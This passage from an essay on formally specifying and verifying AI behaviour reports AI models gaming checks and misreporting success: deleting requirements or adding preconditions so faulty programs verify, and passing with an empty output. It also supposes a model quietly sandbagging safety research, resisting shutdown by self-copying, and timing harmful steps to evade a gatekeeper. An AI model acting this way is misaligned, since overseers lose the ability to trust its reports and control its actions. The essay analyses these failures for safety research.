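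The Galois essay proposes that once a good formal specification exists, verifying the system is "not difficult, merely expensive", but that writing the specification is difficult. The essay grew out of a talk from late 2024. Proofs have taken less work since then, which mostly supports its claim. Rahul Dalal of Succinct used Claude to formalize about thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments in Lean. He reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual factor of ten. Most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds.

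Some of the mistakes in those definitions were hard to see. Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there is", like confusing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". It also defined attackers who knew less than a real attacker would, which makes a security theorem weaker. It failed to produce a workable definition of an interactive protocol, so people designed one by hand.

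However, the cost of a proof also depends on how someone writes the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example about counting the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The first figure is a single cell, and each later one adds all the cells that share a side with the previous figure. A program computes the answer for figure *n* as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted the program at once. With the original description as well, it wrote a specification closer to what the user had asked for:

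*r*(1) = 1, and *r*(*n*) = *r*(*n* − 1) + 4(*n* − 1) for *n* ≥ 2.

The automatic verifier could not prove that the program satisfies this, because the proof needs induction. The induction step is one line of algebra, 2(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) + 1 + 4(*n* − 1) = 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, so the proof is easy for a person or a modern AI prover. But the comparison shows that the easiest specification to prove may be one that merely repeats the program. The Galois hypothesis is also partly circular, since "easy to reason about" is one of the features that make a specification good.

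Writing a specification can also be merely laborious, as with the model of CPython, whose developers can always run CPython to see what it does. It is harder when people must first decide what the system should do. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) similarly argues that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so better programming languages can help only so much.

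### Working without a complete specification

Many useful guarantees don't need a complete specification. The Rust language checks programs for memory errors without anyone specifying what the programs are for, and Anthropic's proofs that 123 libraries don't crash used equally general requirements. Lahiri reports that requirements written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The Galois essay itself recommends learning from test cases, which are small, partial specifications that are immediately useful to developers.

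General requirements don't cover the rules specific to one program, though. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's own implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause a crash or anything else an automated tool would detect. A person or an AI model has to work out the rule before a tool can check it.

Developers can also design systems to be easy to specify. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus concludes from SafeDocs that engineers must model data formats in full detail and should generate the parsing code from the model. Lahiri describes a system that does this, 3DGen. AI agents turn the prose of an internet standard into a formal description of a format, and a verified tool turns the description into a parser. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. The Galois author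 doubts that starting every project with a rigorous specification would be worth the effort. AI-written code weakens this objection because rewriting a system takes less work, but a new format doesn't help with the PDF files that people already have.

An old program can serve as the specification for its replacement because it gives an answer for every input. When Theorem translated a textbook from Rocq into Lean, the Rocq originals served as the specification. For checking a formal model, Tolmach and Klaus recommend comparing outputs on generated inputs, a method that takes less work and that researchers also used for CPython. The replacement inherits the old program's bugs, though, and users may depend on some of them. This approach also requires an old program whose behavior people accept, and nobody has one for honest reporting.

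### Drafting and checking specifications with AI

AI models can draft specifications from documents, code or both, but the drafts often don't match their source. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the software that keeps copies of data consistent in etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original research paper on the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across several leading models, nearly all such drafts had correct syntax, but they scored about 46% on agreement with the code.

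To measure whether a draft expresses what people wanted, researchers test it on examples. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that takes a sorted list and a number and returns the first position of the number, or −1 if it is absent. (Positions start at 0.) Four types of example expose four types of mistake:

| Example | A faithful specification | Mistake that the example exposes |
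|---|---|---|
| Valid input: 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accepts it | Requiring every number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input: 3, 2, 3 | Rejects it | Checking only the length of the list |
| Correct output: −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accepts it | Making no provision for absent numbers |
| Wrong output: position 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Rejects it | Accepting any position where the number occurs |

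The benchmark has 581 tasks from a programming contest site. Some of its examples are inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs, and these revealed errors that the official tests missed. In May 2026, the best model wrote specifications that passed all the tests on 77.8% of tasks, and other leading models did so on 51% to 58%. Newer models probably do better. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of running them missed 26% of the failures.

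Other checks look for requirements that exclude nothing. A specification is vacuous if no input meets its preconditions (the conditions it places on inputs) or if every output meets its postconditions (the conditions it places on outputs). The verifier can often prove that a specification is vacuous. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 7,081 AI-written specifications whose proofs had gone through, and flagged only 104. Incomplete specifications were common, however, and tests on examples rejected 23.6% of the specifications.

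A good specification should also reject broken programs. To test this, researchers make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and count how many altered versions fail verification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports scores for a function that switches letters between upper and lower case. An exact specification scored 0.94, and an AI-written one that left most cases open scored 0.36. An empty specification still scored 0.09, because the verifier failed to prove something unrelated about one of the altered programs. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a simpler variant, in which an AI model proposes plausible wrong outputs and the score is the share that the specification rejects. The score then becomes the reward for training models to write stronger specifications.

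Examples and altered programs can test only the mistakes that someone thought to include. Comparing two independent drafts covers all inputs. If *A* and *B* are two versions of the requirement on the output, a prover can try to show

*A* implies *B*, and *B* implies *A*.

If each draft can be proved to imply the other, the two mean the same thing. If one of the proofs fails, the failure shows where to look for the difference. For example, VerusEval includes a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. One draft required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given a collection of the lists [1], [2] and [3], this draft would accept [9]. The complete draft implies the incomplete one, but not the other way around.

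VerusEval compared each AI draft with a reference specification from the benchmark. Only 63% of the drafts that passed every example were proved equivalent to the reference. Many of the remaining cases were failed proof attempts rather than confirmed differences, and the AI models in the study were fairly old. But the references had mistakes too. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 probably defective. After they repaired one of these, ten of the eleven drafts that had disagreed with it matched. A disagreement between two drafts can therefore reveal an error in either, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are correct, particularly if the same AI model wrote them.

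When a request has two possible readings, none of these methods can determine which one the user meant, so somebody has to ask the user. Lahiri and colleagues developed TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request and looks for an input that gives different outputs. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, the user might be asked whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering no shows that the result should contain no repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

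Kiro, an Amazon coding tool, does something similar with written requirements. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that a language model translates the requirements into logic, a solver looks for contradictions and gaps, and the user gets a question with two possible answers for each problem. Users can also let an AI model choose the answers, which saves time but means they no longer make the decision.

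### When one AI writes the program, the specification and the proof

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a nonempty list. Its result *m* has to meet two requirements:

1. *m* occurs in the list.
2. *m* is at least as large as every number in the list.

An AI writes a program that goes through the list and stores the largest number so far, starting with 0. For the list −5, −3 the program returns 0, which isn't in the list, so the verifier rejects it. The right repair is to start with the first number in the list.

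But an AI that controls the specification has two other ways to get the program accepted. It can delete requirement 1, since 0 meets the remaining requirement of being at least as large as −5 and −3. Or it can keep both requirements and add a precondition that the list contains no negative numbers, so that the theorem no longer covers the input that failed. Either change allows a valid proof about the faulty program, and the verifier reports success as it would for a correct one. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a condition named "MaxCorrect" requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

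AI models have done similar things in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The model's program returned an empty list and passed because the specification supplied with the task was faulty. The newsletter Computer Things describes Claude changing the requirement itself when asked to correct formal models of concurrent programs. When two processes could interfere with each other, Claude often proposed declaring the interference acceptable or assuming that it never happens.

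The C study by Wang and colleagues measured how often a faulty program leads an AI to write a faulty specification. The researchers gave three models 903 wrong programs together with the original requirements, without saying that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but between 4% and 9% of the wrong programs passed, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the specification described the program's wrong behavior as correct rather than merely being weak. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs, though running the models without extended reasoning probably lowered the results.

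When verification failed, the models could revise the specification up to three times, but more revisions did not reliably help. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell. A failed proof can mean that either the specification or the program is wrong, and a model that is allowed to change the specification can easily change the one that was correct.

A verifier can accept most programs even when their specifications are missing or incomplete. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on a standard set of programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, because the examples in the method's prompt didn't have any. The researchers' own system requires every program to refer to a separately written specification, but 11% to 15%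 of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on two benchmarks, most likely in part because the specifications were incomplete.

None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. Dalal's experience was more encouraging, since Claude never took shortcuts as far as he could tell. Even when a mistake in a definition had made a theorem weaker than the one in the paper, Claude proved the stronger version. Dalal had told it never to change definitions or theorem statements without explicit instructions, and he concluded that people should write those parts themselves and leave only the proofs to the AI.

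Another precaution is to have a separate AI write the specification without seeing the program, so that it can't copy the program's mistakes. But in the C study, specifications written from only the requirement and the function's name and inputs led to a successful proof for just 9% of correct programs, compared with 23% for specifications written from the code. This is partly because the proof also needs loop invariants, which depend on how the program works. To address this, one AI could write the pre- and postconditions from the request, a person could approve them, and a second AI could add the invariants without permission to change anything else. The researchers tried a looser version, in which the model first considered the requirement alone but could still rewrite the conditions after seeing the code. Without further revisions, the number of faithful specifications for the wrong programs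 barely changed, rising from 676 to 680 out of 2,709.

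## Rules of conduct in formal language: law, traffic and AI behavior

There is no agreed definition of honest reporting, but people have long written rules for conduct that is about as hard to define. Legislatures decide who counts as a citizen and how closely one car may follow another, and courts settle the cases the wording leaves open. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have translated some of these rules into formal languages, and their work is the closest precedent for formal rules about AI conduct.

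### Citizenship and benefits as programs

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They had translated much of a 1981 law on British citizenship into about 150 rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. The first rule of the Act becomes roughly this:

*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom on a date *d*, *d* is after the Act took effect, and *x* has a parent who on *d* was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

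The Act in turn defines "settled" partly through the phrase "ordinarily resident", which courts have had to interpret. The programmers traced such definitions until they reached facts that an official could look up or ask about.

Some provisions did not fit this simple form. An abandoned baby found in the country counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A birth certificate that turns up later could therefore overturn the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic new facts never undo a proof. The team relied on a feature of Prolog that treats a claim as false when the program cannot prove it. The Act also mentions a grandparent who would have become a citizen "but for his or her death". The team had no general way to reason about what would have happened, so it wrote separate rules for people who had died before the Act took effect.

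For naturalization, an applicant must be "of good character" and have "sufficient knowledge" of a British language. The program did not try to define good character. It could prompt its user to say whether these conditions held, or answer that the person qualifies if the minister finds their character good. Critics such as the legal scholar Philip Leith objected that even apparently clear legal rules get their meaning from the people who interpret them. This is a fair argument against replacing judges with Prolog programs, but most births in Britain raise no question about citizenship that needs a judge.

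Benefit rules contain more arithmetic and fewer such terms. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, presented a programming language designed for law, in which a lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code beneath each article. Statutes usually state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many pages later. Catala keeps this structure. To find a value, the program first checks the exceptions:

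- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its result.
- If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own condition holds.
- If two apply and neither has priority, it reports a conflict.

Researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala and found an error in the official implementation. They also proved the central steps of Catala's compiler correct. But the benefit goes to whoever has "effective and permanent" care of a child, and the program does not determine who that is. It takes the custody arrangement as an input, which a family declares and a caseworker may dispute.

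Even deadlines can be ambiguous. Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) studied what it means to add a month to a date. One month after January 31 could be the last day of February or the first of March, and a person's entitlement can depend on which. They built an analysis that finds where in a program the choice affects the result. Both answers are precise, but somebody has to choose between them.

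French income tax shows how a program can take the place of the law. The tax office has calculated the tax since 1990 using its own programming language. When Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko wrote a modern compiler for that language in 2021, they had to reconstruct the language's exact meaning from the existing system, and they checked the result against the tax office's private tests.

### Safe distance and the rules of the road

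German drivers must keep far enough back that they can normally stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye (2017) turned this requirement into a formula, as part of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They considered the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only gently. The distance between them must be at least

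*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car, *t* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the gentlest braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

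Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), with *t* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 meters per second squared. The rear car covers 21 meters before it reacts and 60.5 while braking, and the front car needs 25 to stop, so the safe distance is 56.5 meters. If the rear car can be relied on to brake as hard as the front one, the safe distance falls to about 26 meters. German drivers learn a rule of thumb that the distance in meters should be half the speed in kilometers per hour, which gives 36 meters here.

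The formula is exact, but whether its result is safe depends on the values chosen for *t*, *a*, *b* and *B*. Cautious values leave a gap that other drivers will keep cutting into, while bolder values rely on good brakes and a dry road. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption such a model must make about other road users and specifies that they should be "reasonably foreseeable", but it does not supply the numbers.

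The Mobileye researchers also showed by induction over time that if every car starts at a safe distance and responds as the rules require, no car runs into the one ahead. This guarantees that a car that follows the rules will not cause such a crash, though another driver may still hit it.

Many road rules concern sequences of events, and for these researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (2020) wrote German motorway rules in this form. Their rule on distance is roughly:

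always: if a car is directly ahead and has not cut in during the last few seconds, the distance to it is at least the safe distance.

The exception is necessary because a driver cannot restore the gap instantly when somebody cuts in. Other terms had to be replaced with measurable conditions. German law forbids braking hard "without compelling reason", and the formal rule instead sets a deceleration threshold for when no vehicle ahead explains the braking. A driver who brakes hard for a child's ball on the road therefore violates the formal rule unless someone adds another exception.

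The Munich team formalized only a handful of rules from a road code with more than fifty sections. The code's first section, which requires constant caution and mutual consideration, would be much harder to formalize. When the team tested its formulas on drone recordings of motorway traffic, it found that ordinary drivers broke some of them. A violation may mean that the driver broke the law or that the formula is stricter than the law as police and courts apply it, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings alone. As with the PDF standard, what people do differs from the written rules, so a self-driving car that always obeyed the formulas would drive differently from the traffic around it.

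### Ethical principles for machines

Some researchers have written rules of conduct for machines directly. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni considered "softbots", programs that pursue a user's goal by issuing computer commands. A softbot told to free disk space could succeed by deleting the user's files. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids robots to harm people. Weld and Etzioni let users attach two instructions to facts about the computer instead of defining harm. "Dont-disturb" rules out plans that violate a stated condition, such as that no file is deleted unless a copy exists on tape. "Restore" permits a temporary change if the softbot undoes it afterwards. A planning program can check plans against both instructions, but someone has to list in advance what to protect.

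Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, studied cases where every available plan violates some ethical principle, such as the emergency landing of a pilotless aircraft. Their method labels each plan with the principles it would violate and ranks the principles by seriousness. They used a model checker to prove that the agent picks the least bad plan under that ranking. The theorem holds even if the labels are wrong, so the aircraft may still land in a field where people are standing if someone has labeled it as empty.

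Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, extend this approach to language models and want formal rules to influence training as well as the choice of actions. Each rule has a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for respecting autonomy, 60 for not manipulating people, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. A few rules, such as non-discrimination in their example, are "hard" and come before all the others. For actions *a* and *b* that are equal on the hard rules, let *P* be the highest priority at which they break different numbers of rules. Then

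*a* is better than *b* if *a* breaks fewer rules of priority *P* than *b* does.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. A true answer endangers a life, and a false one breaks the rule on truthfulness. The two answers already differ at priority 100, so the program selects the lie. This requires no special exception for lying to attackers, and the program still records that the lie broke a rule. If two actions break the same rules, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

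This scheme treats a rule as either broken or not, so an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand rank equally, at priority 100. An assistant that refuses every request also does very well under the scheme, like the sorting program that returns an empty list, because refusing rarely breaks a rule that begins with "never". Drechsler and Plump's emergency rule, which requires help within two steps of a detected threat to life, closes this loophole only for emergencies.

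They acknowledge the most serious limit, which is that the proof does not cover whether the program's input is correct. In one example, an assistant can either apply misleading emotional pressure to a user or present the facts and leave the decision open. The program ranks the second option higher only because its input already describes the first as manipulation. Another component has to read the conversation and set that value to true or false.

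In law, traffic and machine ethics, researchers have formalized quantities, deadlines, permissions and procedures. Legal theorists call terms such as "good character" and "reasonable" open-textured because no definition settles every case in advance. Researchers either replace such a term with something measurable, as with the threshold for hard braking, or ask a person whether it applies, as in the nationality program. A measurable substitute can be wrong in unusual cases, and asking a person takes time and adds a judgment that no proof covers.

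### Sorting the rules that AI companies publish

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is organized around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. In September, Microsoft had published a draft for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft as 37 pages long and meant for models from 2027 onward. Both documents state aims, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

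The table groups ten provisions by what a formal specification of each would have to mention. The ten are only a selection, so the counts do not show what share of either document falls into each group.

| Provision | Company | What a specification would have to mention |
|---|---|---|
| Do not resist shutdown | Microsoft | Actions and state |
| Do not get around a restriction by delegating | OpenAI | Actions and state |
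| When instructions conflict, follow the one with more authority | OpenAI | Actions and state, once someone has identified the conflict |
| Keep private what a user confided elsewhere | OpenAI | Meaning of an output |
| Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | OpenAI | Meaning of an output |
| Do not hide reasoning | Microsoft | Meaning of an output |
| Treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test | OpenAI | A counterfactual |
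| Check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection | OpenAI | A counterfactual |
| Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | OpenAI | A person's interests |
| Attend to the circumstances of the people affected | OpenAI | A person's interests |

Bishop (2026) reports a ban on resisting shutdown in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The ban is partly a rule about deadlines, requiring the system to take no further action after a fixed number of steps once an authorized stop command arrives. However, an AI can also resist shutdown before anyone orders it, for instance by copying itself to another computer. A specification would need to list forbidden preparations, and this list would substitute for the open-textured word "resist".

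Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new provision against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For delegation to other AI agents, one line covers much of it:

permissions of the helper ⊆ permissions of the agent that started it.

Software outside the AI model can enforce such a line. But an agent could persuade a person to do the forbidden thing without exceeding any of its permissions.

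OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions by authority. A program can easily compare two ranks if every instruction carries a reliable record of who issued it. Recognizing that two instructions conflict is harder. "Keep the customer happy" and "never offer refunds," for example, conflict only for some customers.

A privacy provision shows why meaning is difficult to formalize. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and in another asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. A filter could block the word "pregnant", but a request for a place without raw fish and with good alcohol-free drinks might reveal just as much, depending on what the colleagues already suspect. For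 truthfulness, a specification would have to compare the meaning of a statement with the facts, including facts about the information available to the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes the model's own uncertainty in that requirement. A rule against hidden reasoning requires comparing the displayed reasoning with the process in the network that produced the answer.

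The provision on side effects is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that direct effects should count too. In either version, one recorded run is not enough to establish that a model complies, because one would also have to know whether it would have acted the same way without the signs of a test.

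OpenAI also wants a model to consider how users might react to consequences they have overlooked, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it and leave the choice to them. A developer could formalize a substitute, such as a mandatory question before certain emails go out. This replaces an unanswerable question about what someone would think on reflection with a step that can be logged, much as the nationality program turned "good character" into a question for an official. It also produces many pointless questions, because most people who send emails do not regret them.

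The provisions about a person's interests have no comparably good substitute. Two conversations with nearly identical wording may leave one person more able to decide and another more dependent on advice. OpenAI supplements its general provisions with worked examples, which serve a purpose similar to legal precedents. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not help in difficult cases.

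Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Permitting failure is sensible for safety, but people then need to know whether a model failed because it could not do the task or because it did not try.

### A property defined by what the AI could have done

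A model that has doubts about some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, might do poor work without saying so instead of refusing openly. The people who rely on the results would then believe it tried. In a hypothetical test, its developer gives it matched coding tasks, describing some as capabilities research and others as safety research. The model completes 20% of the tasks described as capabilities research and 10% of those described as safety research.

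A boundary property cannot capture this. An agent that gives up on a program has opened no forbidden file and exceeded no limit, and honest agents give up on difficult programs all the time. The fault is that the model could have done better and did not say so. A specification might try to express this by comparing average scores on the same tasks:

average score with the safety description ≥ average score with the capabilities description − ε,

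where ε is a small tolerance.

Formal methods can verify requirements that compare two runs. The proof that seL4 keeps compartments separate compares runs that differ only in secret data, and Project Everest's proofs about timing compare runs with different keys. In those proofs, someone can state exactly what differs between the runs and what must stay the same, whereas here a person has to decide which descriptions refer to the same task. A model that does equally poor work under both descriptions also satisfies the inequality. Ruling that out would require an independent measure of the best the model can do, which nobody has.

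Testing can detect the gap, but only across many tasks. If the tasks are independent, a developer needs roughly 200 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time has far less evidence. The developer will also make the comparison only if someone suspects that the description matters, and a model might hold back because of a factor nobody has thought to vary.

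### Can anyone fix values in advance?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the difficulty goes beyond particular words. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three older problems to argue that no fixed formal statement of human values can keep a highly capable AI aligned. One is David Hume's observation that facts alone do not imply what ought to be. A record that someone chose *A* over *B* is the same whether the choice came from conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, so more records do not settle what the AI should value.

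Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. A utility function ranks all outcomes by assigning each a number, so if Berlin was right, no such function can represent human values faithfully. A designer can keep several objectives separate, but the AI must still pick one option when it acts, whether by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or asking a person each time.

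The third problem is that the AI changes the world its designers wrote the specification for. Spizzirri's example is consent. When designers write "obtain the user's consent", they may mean explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes part of users' daily lives, and users approve things because they have come to trust it. The system still obtains explicit approval, but that approval no longer shows that the user decided freely.

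Spizzirri thinks the usual remedies undermine one another. Learning values from behavior works best if people's values are consistent, but Berlin denied that they are. Keeping several objectives requires each to keep its meaning, which the example of consent puts in doubt. New data does not restore that meaning if people answer in the old vocabulary. Spizzirri does not claim to prove that every remedy must fail, and attributes the trap to specifications that no longer change in response to what they govern.

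Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that people can reconstruct intentions after the fact. If any bad outcome counts as "unintended", a claim of misalignment becomes untestable, so somebody must specify the target beforehand. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann replies that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the move may still help, because people have formalized procedures much more successfully than values. For example, an election can have a precise result even if citizens disagree about what is good.

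The argument is persuasive against a complete specification of human values but much weaker against partial rules, as both critics grant. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, and Großmann accepts that narrow objectives can be met under restricted conditions. A payment limit removes some actions and leaves the choice among the rest to other considerations, without ranking liberty against equality. Berlin's objection therefore applies much more to Drechsler and Plump's list of priorities than to a list of permissions. Formal rules can also change. Parliament has amended the Nationality Act many times, and AI systems can now redo the proofs with modest resources when a rule changes, though someone still has to notice that the rule needs changing.

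The example of consent does affect even the simplest permission rules. Drechsler and Plump write one of them as follows:

always: if the system takes a dangerous action, then a person has authorized it.

The formula refers only to actions and state, so a program can check it at every step. But it remains true even if the AI has manipulated the person into agreeing. The value of this boundary property therefore depends on a content property, non-manipulation, that nobody can specify. Lawmakers faced the same problem with signatures and added further procedures. In England, for example, a valid will normally needs two witnesses. An operator could similarly require approval from a second person who has had no contact with the AI. This requirement is easy to specify, and it makes manipulation harder without a definition of manipulation.

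## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Once people have agreed on a requirement for an AI system and written it in a formal language, someone still has to show that the system satisfies it. The requirement could be, for example, that two people must approve every payment. Several papers published since 2025 argue that showing this is impossible in principle for capable AI systems. The classical mathematics they rely on is sound, but some of the papers draw conclusions from it that are too broad.

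### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such an algorithm, *D*, existed. One could then write a program *G* that takes the code of any program and uses *D* to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. *G* then runs forever if *D* predicts stopping, and stops otherwise. When *G* is run on its own code, *D*'s prediction is wrong either way, so *D* cannot exist.

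Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 from stopping to almost everything else that programs do:

if a property depends only on a program's behavior, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Take the property "never deletes the customer records". For any program *M* and input *w*, one can write a new program with two steps:

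1. Run *M* on *w* in isolation, so that it can't affect anything outside.
2. If *M* stops, delete the customer records.

The new program is safe exactly when *M* runs forever on *w*. An algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore decide, for any *M* and *w*, whether *M* stops on *w*, which Turing proved impossible.

The general proof works the same way. We choose a program *q* that has the property if a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks it, and lacks the property otherwise. We then replace the second step with "behave like *q*". Whether the new program has the property again depends on whether *M* stops.

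Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides, for every program, whether it is safe. It doesn't imply that any particular program's safety is unprovable. Some programs are safe but can't be proved safe, though nobody is likely to write one by accident. One example searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and deletes records if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, its safety cannot be proved from those axioms.

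### Catching violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this mathematics to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approvals and one for refusals, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation and may run for as long as they like. For three simple rules, the paper proves the following:

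| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program long enough exposes any forbidden action it takes, but a program that has taken none in a million steps may still take one on the next. To detect a leaked secret, the gatekeeper compares two runs that differ only in the secret. If one run has output a number and the other hasn't, the second may never output one, which would leak information about the secret, or it may just be slower.

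The proof also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that would meet the rulebook's standard, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that approves only safe programs can never approve this one, because the program would then find the evidence and perform the action. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

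The proofs support the paper's title under the stated assumptions, but they don't show that the problem is common. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of eight steps missed 30.2%, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. However, an AI system trying to get a harmful program approved would not write it at random and could easily delay the harmful step.

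### Three papers on alignment

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems over all inputs can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. A procedure is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

One of Agarwal's two arguments concerns computation. Rice's theorem covers AI systems that can carry out any computation, but Agarwal acknowledges that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision cannot. For these models, the paper relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking certain simple requirements on a neural network is NP-complete. A method that could check them quickly for every network would also solve a large class of other problems quickly, and most computer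 scientists believe no such method exists.

This supports the claim for some requirements, but Agarwal makes it for every requirement that some systems meet and others don't. One such requirement is that a network's output for input zero is positive, and we can check this by running the network once.

Agarwal's other argument is that a fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. The proof assumes that the checker learns about a system only by testing it, but a checker could also read the network's weights. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input below 0.04 or above 0.06. But a checker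 can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and a tester who knows the limit can tell the two systems apart by trying 0.05 as an input. The argument is more convincing for complicated systems, where nobody knows which inputs to try.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. The most solid of its several proofs shows that perfect safety is hard to check. The proof uses a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables and an AI system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for it and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete. One failing input refutes the claim, but no known method always confirms it quickly when it is true.

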